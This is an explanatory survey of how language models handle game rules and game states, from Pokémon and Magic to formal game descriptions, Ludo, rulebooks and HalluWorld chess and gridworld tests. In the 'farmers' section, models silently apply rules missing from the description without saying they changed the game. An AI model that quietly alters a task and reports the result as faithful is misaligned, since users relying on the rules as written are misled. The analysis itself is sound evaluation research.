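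Knowing the type chart doesn't guarantee good play either. GPT-4 won 26% of 100 battles against a simple scripted opponent, compared with about 60% for human players. Hu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's frequent weak attacks to the number of comparisons a battle requires, since the player has to consider the types of both teams and of every available attack. If so, many of these weak attacks were inference errors. GPT-4 probably also failed to recall some type relations, because it won considerably more often when the prompt listed them.

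Some rules that matter in a battle aren't in the chart, so a model can score perfectly on its 324 cells and still choose attacks that do nothing. In one of their battles, the model kept using a Water attack on a Toxicroak, a creature whose special ability, Dry Skin, can cancel damage from Water attacks. The attack did nothing, the description of the battle left out the game's "Immune" message, and the opponent used the free turns to triple its attack strength.

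### One chart, three versions

The type chart has also changed over time. The first games, from 1996, had 15 types. Gold and Silver added Dark and Steel in 1999, and X and Y added Fairy in 2013. The designers changed six existing values along the way:

| Attack and target | Red and Blue | Gold and Silver | X and Y onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost on Psychic | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bug on Poison | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
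| Poison on Bug | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ice on Fire | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ghost on Steel | no Steel type | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dark on Steel | no Steel type | 0.5 | 1 |

"Ghost attacks do double damage to Psychic creatures" is true in the current games but false in Pokémon Blue. A model that applies it in Blue is using a rule from another version. An experimenter who checks the answer against only one version's type chart can't tell whether the model made the rule up.

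Overall accuracy is almost useless for detecting whether a model has mixed up versions. A model that had learned only the Gold and Silver chart would use the wrong version every time, yet it would still be right today about 287 of the 289 cells in that chart, or 99%.

The changes also limit how many of GPT-4's errors could come from older games. Hu and colleagues' totals match the current chart, so an answer from an older game would count as wrong in at most six cells. Poison on Bug can be ruled out because the old answer was "double", which GPT-4 never gave for a standard cell. That leaves at most five of the 62 errors. GPT-4 answered "none" for only one double-damage cell, and Ghost on Psychic is the only double-damage cell that ever had a value of zero. This suggests that the error came from an older game, but the totals don't show whether the cell was Ghost on Psychic.

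A direct test would name the game in the question and focus on the six cells. A model that knows both versions should answer 0 for a Ghost attack on a Psychic creature in Blue and 2 in a current game. If it answers 2 for both, it probably remembers one chart and uses it for every game. If the question doesn't name a game, both answers are defensible, so the experimenter shouldn't count either as a hallucination.

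### Tea for a thirsty guard

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the best-known case of a mixed-up version, which occurred while Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Pokémon Blue. The independent developer Joel Zhang ran the project and built the harness. In Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player hands over a drink bought from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants a special item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini repeatedly treated the TEA as necessary and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

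This is a clear example of a variant rule. Gemini's prompt named the game as Pokémon Blue, but that wasn't enough to keep the other version's rules out. The two games share most of their story and places, so nearly everything a model learned in training about this guard fits both.

The same model could recall rules correctly. After losing to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water Pokémon, it spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu (Electric) and a Bellsprout (Grass), and won the rematch. Both types are strong against Water in every version, so a model that confused the versions would have made the same choice, and its confusion would show only where the versions differ.

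The many hours depend heavily on the harness, so they don't reliably measure how badly Gemini remembered the rule. The software stored summaries of past play and a list of current goals, and included both in later prompts. Once a false goal was in those notes, Gemini kept treating it as established. Google calls this *context poisoning* and reports that it could take a very long time to undo. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini checked the play for hallucinations, but it read the same context, and Google lists this reviewer among the causes of such fixations. A reviewer with the same training may also remember the same wrong rule.

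For a second run, the prompt instructed Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where wild Pokémon appear. This seems to have partly worked, as the model avoided several hallucinations from other games. It may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. This is hard to avoid with such a broad instruction, which covers correct knowledge of Blue as well as false. A narrower instruction, such as "there is no TEA in this game", would leave the rest of the model's knowledge alone, but someone has to know about the error first.

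Two playthroughs are too few to measure how often Gemini mixed up the versions or how much the new prompt helped. Zhang also changed the harness during the project, for example by adding a tool for boulder puzzles, so the prompt may not have been the only difference between the runs. A better experiment would be to save the game in front of the guard, clear the notes, and restart 20 times with each prompt. The experimenter could also ask Gemini separately what the guard wants in Blue and in FireRed, to check whether it knew the right rule but failed to use it.

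### Newer models, card games and role-playing games

Later Pokémon experiments mostly don't test whether a model can recall the type chart. *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned on, chose attacks that exploited a type advantage in 78% of its decisions. But the prompt included the type chart, so faulty recall can't explain the other 22%. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 324-cell test on a 2026 model, and we can't estimate how such a model would do from GPT-4's 81%.

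Tests based on other games often have the same limitation. *DungeonBench* (2026), which uses combat from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, gives the model a list of legal options and tools for looking up the rules. This is a sensible way to compare tactics, but a model could do well without remembering any of the rules.

MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026) comes closer for the trading card game Magic: The Gathering by having models play out turns without a rules engine. The model uses a tool to draw, return and shuffle cards, but has to manage everything else itself. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 95.4 out of 100, Claude Fable 5 90.3, Claude Opus 4.8 39.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.8.

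The low scores probably don't mean that those models had forgotten the rules of Magic. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, scored 68.2, and it is unlikely to remember far more about the game than Opus 4.8. The published examples of failure also look more like mistakes in tracking cards. Opus 4.8 wrongly returned a card to the deck and then reported its own mistake, and GPT-5.5 forgot to put some cards back. The models also worked from a large system prompt, so the scores don't measure only what they remembered from training.

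A more serious problem is that GPT-5.5 did the grading. If it misremembered a rule, it could make the same mistake as a player and as a judge, and mark down a rival that played correctly. MTG Auto Deck found that models were much better at judging whether a turn was legal than at carrying one out, which is some reason to trust the grades, but the player and the judge could still share a false rule. Questions with fixed answers would avoid this. *MTG-Eval*, a dataset of 80,032 questions and answers about Magic, has 27,104 on the rules and draws on official rulings, so it could be a starting point for such a test.

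The largest of these tests uses Call of Cthulhu, a tabletop role-playing game about investigating supernatural horrors. Players say what their characters do, and the game master decides whether the action needs a dice roll. The rules call for one when the outcome is uncertain, failure would matter and the action isn't routine. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on this decision, using 5,376 player statements. Experienced game masters checked the answer key. Their judgment is a looser standard than a type chart, although the paper kept only cases where several game masters agreed that a roll was necessary.

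As with the type chart, the baseline is the score of a constant answer. Six in seven of the statements require a roll, so a program that always demanded one would be wrong 14.3% of the time. GPT-5 was also wrong 14.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was wrong 18.2% of the time. The program would make all its errors on actions that don't need a roll, but both models got every one of those right and erred only by letting players skip required rolls. The overall error rate was 7.2% for GPT-5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026.

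Chen and colleagues also worded each action in four ways, which helps to separate a missing rule from a failure to apply one. For example, a player might just try to climb a wall, or might argue that the climb will be easy because the bricks are rough. GPT-5.4 was wrong 8.3% of the time with plain wording and 43.1% of the time with a spurious argument of this kind. The action and the rule were the same in both cases, so a gap in the model's memory can't explain the difference. In most cases where the argument worked, GPT-5.4 had required the roll when the player didn't argue.

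## Rules supplied in the prompt and rules the model adds

A model that answers from memory may get a rule wrong because it never learned the right one. If the prompt contains the complete rules, errors must have another cause, and one possibility is that the model adds rules of its own. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Maciej Świechowski, Adam Żychowski and Jacek Mańdziuk, February 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind.

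### Games written as logic

The researchers used 35 games written in the Game Description Language, a formal language for programs that have to play games they haven't seen before. One of its rules looks like this:

```
(<= (next (cell ?u ?v b))
    (does ?player (move ?p ?u ?v ?x ?y)))
```

The symbol `<=` means "if", and words that begin with a question mark are variables. So if a player moves piece *p* from square (*u*, *v*) to square (*x*, *y*), square (*u*, *v*) is blank (`b`) in the next state.

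In this language, any fact that doesn't follow from the rules is false, and no fact carries over automatically from one state to the next. After each move, the engine discards the old state and builds the new one only from facts that the rules produce, so a piece that nobody moves stays where it is only because a rule puts it there again.

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained the full description of a game and one of four tasks. The model had to reply with only the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the engine's, averaged over the 35 games.

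| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next state after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| List every legal move | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Give the state after five moves from the start | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

All four models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Llama 3.3 has no thinking setting, so it had to write each answer immediately, which probably explains part of its low scores.

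The averages also depend on the choice of games. The researchers started with 86 games and kept those with the largest states, those that changed most from move to move, and those on which models had done especially well, especially badly or very differently from one another. This is a good way to find interesting errors, but it doesn't produce a typical sample.

Exact matching is an especially strict measure for long lists. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed all the legal moves correctly only 15% of the time. The researchers also measured overlap, which is the number of items that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. Gemini's average overlap for chess moves was 0.78. A model that left out six or seven of 30 legal moves would score about the same.

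Playing chess requires only one legal move at a time, and in the contest that *Game Arena* (2026) describes, a model without a list of legal moves gets four attempts at each move. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at making single legal moves than the 15% suggests. When it chose its own five moves from the start of a chess game, its average overlap with the correct final state was 0.915. A single illegal move would have reduced its score for that trial to zero, so it must have made only legal moves in more than nine trials out of ten. However, opening moves are the easiest to remember.

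### Five moves in a row

If every move carries the same risk of error, and any error makes the final state wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro should get five moves right with probability 0.956⁵ ≈ 0.80. It scored 0.734, but this comparison can't support the conclusion that the model becomes less reliable as the game goes on.

One reason is that the scores are averages over different games. Suppose a model gets single moves right 100% of the time in one game and 50% in another. Its average is 0.75, which predicts a score of 0.75⁵, or 0.24, after five moves. But it would still be right 100% of the time in the first game and 3% in the second, for an average of 0.52. The same effect explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.591 after five moves, although 0.836⁵ is only 0.41. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, taking the fifth power game by game raises the prediction from 0.80 to 0.83, so its score falls even further below the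 prediction.

The tasks also differ in where the starting state comes from. The prompt supplies it for a single move, but for a sequence of moves the model has to work it out from the rules, which accounted for much of the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.3% when it had to work out the starting state and apply one move. Four more moves at its ordinary rate of 95.6% per move would give 0.863 × 0.956⁴ ≈ 72%, slightly below the 73.4% it achieved on five moves.

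Deriving the starting state is therefore enough to explain the shortfall, and there is no sign that later moves were more prone to error. After ten moves the model still scored 0.703, while the same formula predicts 0.58. Many of the games were easy for the model at any length.

### Vanishing squares and missing farm rules

Two small versions of checkers account for more than half of the points that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost by having to derive the starting state. In both games, the model was right every time when the prompt supplied the state and wrong every time when it had to start from the beginning and apply one move.

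In these games, the starting state includes both the black and the white squares, but the rules that produce the next state mention only the black ones, so the white squares disappear after the first move. Models often kept them, and Gemini's overlap of about 0.5 with the correct state is roughly what we would expect from an answer with twice as many squares as it should have. States from later in a game presumably contained no white squares, so the problem didn't arise there.

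In effect, the models added a rule that squares don't vanish. Most people would do the same, but the task was to follow the description, which contains no such rule.

The game *farmers* has a similar gap. Its players buy and grow goods, and the researchers noticed that the description lacked two rules that common sense would suggest: a player who buys one kind of good should lose any goods of another kind, and so should a player who grows one. The game works without these rules. For example, if the goods were wheat and cotton, a player who held wheat and bought cotton would keep both.

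The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, and it identified the missing rules. But in the experiments, where the models only had to work out what happened next, they removed the goods as if those rules existed and gave no sign that they had changed the game.

This is a clear case of an invented rule, although the game's designer may well have meant to include it. The designer might welcome the correction if the model announced it, but someone relying on the model to simulate the rules as written would get a wrong answer that looks sensible.

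It's less clear how often this happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% of single moves right in *farmers*, so either it usually followed the rules as given or few of the test positions gave it a reason to apply rules the prompt left out. Its score fell to 55% after two moves and 30% after five. That drop would fit an added rule that matters only once players own something, but the paper doesn't separate errors caused by added rules from other errors.

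The question about mistakes also needs a control. A model told that something may be wrong might find "missing" rules in a complete description too, and the paper doesn't report asking about one. It would also be useful to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to follow the description even where it looks mistaken, since the original prompt asked for the "exact" state but gave no such warning. If the extra sentence fixed the errors, the models had probably been correcting apparent mistakes in the rules rather than misreading them.

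### Diagonal moves and misplaced brackets

The forbidden diagonal moves that models proposed in *battlebrushes* were probably inference errors rather than the result of an invented rule. When the task was to list every legal move in this game, both Gemini models and GPT-OSS gave a perfect list in every trial, with no diagonals. The Gemini models can therefore have proposed diagonals only when they were choosing their own moves. If they had added a rule allowing diagonals, they should have listed those moves as well. More likely, the models had the right rule but failed to apply it while they were also choosing moves and updating the state.

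In *Battlebrushes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct state after five moves in only 30% of trials, while the weaker Flash model was right in all of them. The paper gives two explanations in different places. One is that complex interactions in the game amplify early errors. The other is that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the relevant facts but repeatedly misplaced its brackets, so the engine couldn't read the answer.

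The second explanation fits the numbers much better. If small errors had built up, many answers would have been partly right, and the average overlap would have been well above 0.30. It was exactly 0.30, so every answer was either perfect or scored zero, the score given to unreadable text. Errors that build up also can't explain why the model scored 5% after two moves and 90% after ten.

So this was almost certainly a format error. Counting all the *battlebrushes* answers as correct would raise Gemini's five-move average by only two percentage points, to about 75%. But the same pattern appears elsewhere, such as in checkers with compulsory jumps, where the exact score and the overlap were both 0.75 after five moves. Some of the apparent reasoning errors in the averages are therefore probably punctuation errors.

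### The same games with different names

A game description usually contains words such as "capture", "rook" and "cell", which a model has seen in many other games. To find out how much the models relied on these words, the researchers replaced them, kept the rules the same and repeated the five-move task. They replaced "cell", for instance, with the placeholder `term12`, the invented compound `openvessel` or the random string `AoinIj6`.

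| Names in the description | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The comparison between random strings and dictionary words is the best evidence that models add outside rules based on what words usually mean. Both remove the original meaning, but dictionary words also add a misleading one, and all four models did worse with them. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama, whose scores were low throughout. Two of those three significant results only just passed the usual threshold, and the researchers ran 24 such comparisons, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single test.

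Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave a perfect state after five moves in 64% of trials when the names were gibberish, a drop from 73% that wasn't statistically significant. It could hardly have recalled what an `AoinIj6` normally does, so it must have got most of its answers from the rules in the prompt. A model could still recognize a famous game by its structure, since chess has the same pattern of rules whatever its pieces are called.

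GPT-OSS, by contrast, fell from 39% to 8% with placeholders, so it relied heavily on the familiar names. That doesn't prove that it was importing rules, because meaningful names also make it easier to keep track of which symbol is which. A model may confuse `term12` with `term13` without having any false belief about the game. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between scores with original names and with placeholders grew from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten, which could reflect imported rules or confused symbols.

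The two games with gaps in their rules allow a more direct check. If the word "buy" or the names of the goods led the models to add the rules missing from *farmers*, replacing those words should help. With random strings in their place, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in that game rose from 30% to 35% and Flash's from 15% to 30%, although both models' averages over all games fell. The increases in *farmers* fit this explanation, but each game's scores seem to come from 20 trials, so they amount to one trial for Pro and three for Flash.

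On the small checkers games, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0 and 5% under every naming scheme, and its overlap with the correct state stayed close to 0.5. It apparently kept the white squares whatever they were called, so familiar words can't be the only source of added rules. The model seems to apply a general default that things stay as they are unless somebody changes them, which is correct in nearly every game.

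### Familiar games with something changed

The reverse experiment keeps the familiar words but changes the rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on ordinary tasks and on altered versions of them, such as addition in an unusual number base. The models usually beat chance on the altered versions but did much worse than on the ordinary ones, whether or not they reasoned step by step first.

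The researchers also asked separate, simpler questions to check that a model had understood the change, a control that many later tests lack. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so in most cases it understood the new condition even though it couldn't apply it reliably.

For chess, the researchers swapped some of the pieces in the starting position and asked whether moves were legal. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*, an article about the study, reports that the models did no better than random guessing. Familiarity with ordinary chess might hurt their performance. If the knights and bishops trade places, for example, the piece on g1 is a bishop and can't jump to f3. In ordinary chess, the knight on g1 makes that move in a very large share of recorded games.

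This test changes the state, not the rules, because a bishop still moves like a bishop. A model that treats the piece on g1 as a knight has made a state error. The result is also more than three years old. In the general game playing study, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact chess position after five moves in 55% of trials with random names, compared with 65% with the original names. Tracking a position is a different task from judging moves after a swap, but the result suggests that newer models depend much less on a game looking familiar.

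### An exact finish in Ludo

In *LUDOBENCH* (April 2026), Qwen-Plus made nearly all its illegal moves in positions where a piece could overshoot the finish, even though the prompt gave the rule twice, saying that pieces must land exactly on the final square and that overshooting it is illegal. The prompt also gave the position of every piece, the dice roll and the number of the final square, but it didn't list the legal moves.

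The table shows how often each model chose an illegal move in two kinds of position (40 of each) and its average rate across 11 kinds.

| Model | A piece would overshoot | A piece is blocked by another of the same colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0% | 3% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 3% | under 1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 43% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 20% | 10% |
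| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 28% | 39% |

Two of the other models never broke the exact-finish rule, and Gemma had more trouble with blocked pieces, which suggests that the exact-finish rule is not simply hard to apply. Many versions of Ludo let a player's pieces share a square. This prompt forbade it, but Gemma may have made its errors by following a version it had learned.

Qwen-Plus may also have made an arithmetic slip. If a piece is on square 55, the final square is 57 and the roll is 4, the model has to add 4 to 55 and recognise that 59 is too high. The sum is easy, but the prompt required the number of the chosen piece first and a one-line reason afterwards, so a model without a thinking setting had to choose a piece before writing out any calculation. Asking for the calculation first would show whether Qwen-Plus was ignoring the rule or only failing to check it.

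Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, made no illegal moves in the three kinds of position where the roll was a six, but 28 to 68% of its moves in the other kinds were illegal. A piece can enter the board only on a six, so on other rolls the model may have been trying to move pieces that hadn't yet entered. The researchers suggest instead that decisions were simpler when the roll was a six. Checking which illegal piece the model chose each time would settle the question.

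### Rulebooks with pictures

Formal descriptions and short lists of rules are much tidier than the rulebook in a board game's box. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) tested models on real rulebooks. Their benchmark, also called LudoBench but unrelated to Ludo, contains 638 questions about pictures of five board games in progress. The games' rulebooks range from four pages for Kingdomino to 44 for Pax Renaissance.

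Nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered each question with no rulebook, with the rulebook's text, or with images of its pages. Averaged over the three conditions, they correctly answered 63% of questions about what was on the table, 36% of questions that required a rule, and 8% of puzzles about the best next moves. People who play board games as a hobby and had the rulebook scored 97%, 89% and 82%.

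The text of the rules helped all nine models, but by at most about seven percentage points. That figure understates the benefit, since nearly a third of the questions didn't require any rules. Images of the rulebook's pages helped the GPT and Claude models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with them than with no rulebook. People generally find a rulebook's diagrams helpful, so this is a weakness, though Gemini 3 Pro didn't share it.

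Peper and colleagues then looked more closely at how GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 30 questions about the rules of Pax Renaissance. For each answer, they recorded whether the model had found the relevant rule and whether it had reached the right conclusion.

| Rulebook | Found the right rule | Right answer | Found the rule but answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Text | 22 | 16 | 8 |
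| Images | 27 | 15 | 12 |

With images, GPT-4o found the right rule 90% of the time but got half of the questions wrong. It had the rule it needed in 12 of those 15 failures. One question asked how many blue concessions, a kind of trading right, were on the map. The model correctly explained that blue pawns represent them, then counted four when there were two. A better rulebook would not fix this state error.

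Other answers broke the rules more directly. In Kingdomino, players build a kingdom out of dominoes. OpenAI's o1 placed the two halves of one domino in different parts of the kingdom, which no rule allows. It also counted a bonus for filling the whole grid, although too few dominoes remained to fill it. It predicted a score of 57 points, but the highest possible score was 38.

The examples in a rulebook can be a source of false information about the current game. Peper and colleagues found answers that seemed to mix the two up. In one Pax Renaissance question, Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrongly credited the blue player with three kingdoms and a concession between Hungary and Byzantium. The rulebook repeatedly uses those kingdoms in its examples, and one example has a blue concession on that border. On the same question, GPT-4.1 picked the right kind of victory for the blue player to aim for, but wrongly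 decided that it wasn't available yet, as is the case in one of the rulebook's examples.

This habit can produce correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't read which kings the queen on one card was allowed to marry, and said so. It chose the king of Hungary, apparently because of a sample marriage in the rulebook, and happened to be right.

These explanations are guesses based on a few striking matches, but they would be easy to test. An experimenter could move the concession in the rulebook's example to a different border and repeat the question. If the false concession moved too, it must have come from the example.

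## Keeping track of the state of a game

In the Pax Renaissance questions, models could see a picture of the board. In many games, they get less help. A chess record, for example, lists only the moves, so the reader has to work out where the pieces are now.

To track the state of a game, a model needs a starting state, an update after each move, and a readout, which is an answer to a question about the current state, such as "What is on f3?" An error in the starting state or in an update carries over into later positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro made starting-state errors in the formal games. An error in the readout makes one answer wrong but may not affect anything else.

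Standard algebraic notation (SAN) usually leaves out a chess piece's starting square, so a model that has lost track of the position may be unable to update it after the next move.

A model can reach a right answer in three ways. It may write out the position in its reasoning, where anyone with access to the reasoning can check it. It may hold the position in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads the moves. Or it may guess from typical games. By move 20 of a human game, White's king is very often on g1, so a model that always answers "g1" will be right fairly often without following the game.

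*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of successful guessing. In its version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. Random moves are illegal more often in real games, but a legal move is weak evidence of tracking the board in any game where habitual moves are usually legal.

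### Five kinds of question

HalluWorld, the May 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has questions whose answers are harder to guess. There are 350 questions about chess, 839 about a gridworld and 529 about work in a computer terminal. The gridworld is a set of small rooms with keys, doors, boulders, fire and rising water. The terminal questions are about long records of commands and their output, which the researchers collected while an older model, GPT-4o-mini, attempted software tasks.

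In chess and the gridworld, the simulator computes the correct answers. For the terminal tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers from records of the session and its file changes, so wrong labels are more likely.

The benchmark sorts its questions into five categories. The table gives the percentage that GPT-5.5 got wrong with thinking turned on.

| Category | What the question requires | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
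|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Reading the current observation | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Memory | Combining earlier observations or moves | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Causal | Working out what an action would lead to | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty | Recognising when the evidence doesn't settle the answer | 0.1 | not asked | 23.1 |
| Compound | Several of these at once | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

No category of question is hard in every environment. GPT-5.5 got a quarter of the causal questions wrong in the gridworld but almost none in chess or the terminal. It nearly always recognised unanswerable questions in the gridworld but often missed them after reading tens of thousands of characters of terminal output.

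Errors build up mainly when there is a lot to remember. In a separate experiment, models answered questions at different points along a route through the gridworld. In levels with several connected rooms, the error rate rose by about 6.5 percentage points with each fifth of the route. In the other levels it changed by less than two points per fifth, and in some it fell, so a long route doesn't seem to be a problem in itself.

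### Chess questions with and without a board

The prompt for the perceptual and causal questions in chess shows the board after a series of random moves from a puzzle position. The perceptual questions ask whether one piece can legally capture another, whether an attacked piece has a defender, and whether a piece is hanging (attacked with no defender). The causal questions ask whether a given move would leave the side to move in check, or how many pieces would lose their last defender after one or two moves.

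A model can answer these questions without having followed a game. If it gets one wrong, it has misread the board, made a rule error or made an inference error. In the causal questions, it may also have updated the position wrongly.

The other two categories do not show the board. A memory question lists between 25 and 88 moves and asks how many pieces of one colour were captured. A compound question gives more than 40 moves in SAN and asks for one legal move. The benchmark uses only games that end with few legal moves, so a guess is unlikely to succeed. In one sample question, White has only five legal moves, all with the king.

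The compound question is the better test of tracking because reliably naming a legal move requires reconstructing at least part of the board. In the sample memory question, each move appears in both notations, as in `f5h5 (Qxh5)`, and SAN marks every capture with an `x`. A model could therefore answer by counting the marks on one player's moves, without knowing where the pieces are.

The table shows error rates for three models, in percent, when the prompt didn't include a FEN.

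| Model | Thinking | All | Perceptual | Causal | Memory | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 48.3 | 47.3 | 43.0 | 85.4 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 24.7 | 22.7 | 48.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 33.3 | 28.0 | 50.0 | 29.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | yes | 22.4 | 7.3 | 13.0 | 75.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no | 60.9 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 83.3 | 92.0 |

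GPT-5.5 with thinking made one error in about 350 questions, so by May 2026 this part of the benchmark was too easy to measure the limits of the best models.

Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, could follow a long game well but often failed to work out what a printed position implied, even though that looks like the easier task. Of the 86 errors it made with thinking, 48 were on causal questions, 34 were on perceptual ones, and only four were on the questions that hid the board. GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern, since thinking fixed most of its errors with a printed board but few of its errors in counting captures.

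Without thinking, GPT-5.5 did hardly better on the yes-or-no perceptual questions than the 50% expected from guessing, yet it named a legal move after a long game 74% of the time. It may be relevant that continuing a game record is a much more common task in training text than deciding whether a pawn has a defender.

### Room to write

By default, HalluWorld gave each model 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its answer and gave thinking models about 16,000 more for thinking. Liu and colleagues warn that this difference partly explains the gap between thinking and standard models in the terminal and gridworld tasks.

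The same default limit seems to apply to chess, where it could matter even more. It leaves room for a "yes" but not for writing out the board after each of 50 moves. A model that began to do so might reach the limit before giving its answer, and the benchmark would then count a format error as a hallucination. The 48.3% is therefore best read as GPT-5.5's error rate when it has to answer almost immediately. Even without the thinking setting, it might do much better if it had room to show its working.

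However, unequal limits can't explain everything. Opus 4.6 still got 48% of causal chess questions wrong with the larger allowance, compared with 50% without it. In the gridworld, GPT-5.5's error rate was about 5% with or without thinking.

When the researchers added a false FEN to the prompt, with two pieces swapped, the error rate of GPT-5.5 with thinking rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. The increase came mostly from causal questions, even though the prompts for those also contained the correct board.

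But the false FEN helped several weaker models with the compound questions. GPT-4o's error rate on these fell from 90% to 46%, and GPT-5.5's error rate without thinking fell from 26% to 8%. The most likely reason is that a nearly correct position was better than any position they could reconstruct from the moves. If so, many of their failures without the FEN were state errors, since the same models could often name a legal move once they had a position to work from.

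### When thinking or a written rule makes things worse

Thinking increased some models' errors in the gridworld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19.7% of causal questions wrong without thinking, 24.0% at the medium setting and 27.1% at the highest. Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 20.1% without thinking to 25.2% at the medium setting. Unequal token limits can't be the cause, because they favour the thinking models.

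Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer simulation gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states. That could be true of the Claude models, but GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions stayed between 24% and 26% at every setting they tried, including no thinking, so there is no good reason to think the effect is general.

In the terminal tasks, thinking mostly helped. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the highest setting, and GPT-5.5's rose from 86.4% without thinking to 94.1% at the medium setting. On the 104 uncertainty questions, GPT-5.5 got four fewer right at the medium setting than without thinking, but at the high setting it did better than without thinking.

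A correct written rule can also coincide with more errors. One gridworld level contains a chain of three steps with permanent effects, and a notice board in the room accurately states this rule. Without thinking, Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of questions wrong when the researchers removed the notice and 42.0% when they left it in place. Its error rate also rose with thinking, from 27.8% without the notice to 46.1% with it, so the increase probably wasn't due to chance.

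Of the 15 models and settings in the researchers' comparison, eight made fewer errors with the notice, two made the same number and five made more. GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell from 28.7% to 8.8%. The researchers conclude that written rules can derail a model's reasoning about cause and effect even when they are accurate, which may be a fair description of Opus 4.6 but not of most of the models. The notice gives a model the right rule, but the model still has to combine it with what it has observed, and this seems to go wrong in different ways for different models.

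### Comparing positions by the moves they allow

The questions above test one fact about a position at a time. Another approach is to ask the model for the whole position and measure how far its answer is from the true one. The obvious measures are the number of wrong squares and the edit distance, which is the number of character changes needed to correct the FEN. Both can be misleading. If a model leaves out one king, more than 98% of the squares are still right, but the position is illegal.

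*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the legal moves in the predicted position with those in the true position. Precision is the share of the predicted position's legal moves that are also legal in the true one. Recall is the share of the true position's legal moves that are also legal in the predicted one.

For example, suppose White has a king on g1 and a rook on a1, Black has a king on g8 and a pawn on a7, and White is to move. The rook has six moves up the board, including the capture on a7, and five along the row. The king has five moves, so White has 16 in total. The table compares two predictions that each get one square wrong.

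| Error in the predicted position | Edit distance | Legal moves in the prediction | Legal in both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pawn on a7 is missing | 2 | 17 | 16 | 94% | 100% |
| A bishop is on a1 instead of the rook | 1 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 31% |

A player who relied on the prediction with the bishop would be wrong about every move by the piece on a1, but missing the pawn would make the player wrong about only one move, the rook's jump to a8. Yet the bishop is the smaller error by edit distance.

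The full measure uses sequences of moves because some errors show up only after further moves. A program plays random legal moves from the predicted position, four in the main experiment, and checks whether the whole sequence is also legal from the true position. Longer sequences make the test stricter. If 90% of the moves at each step are also legal from the true position, only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of four-move sequences will be legal throughout.

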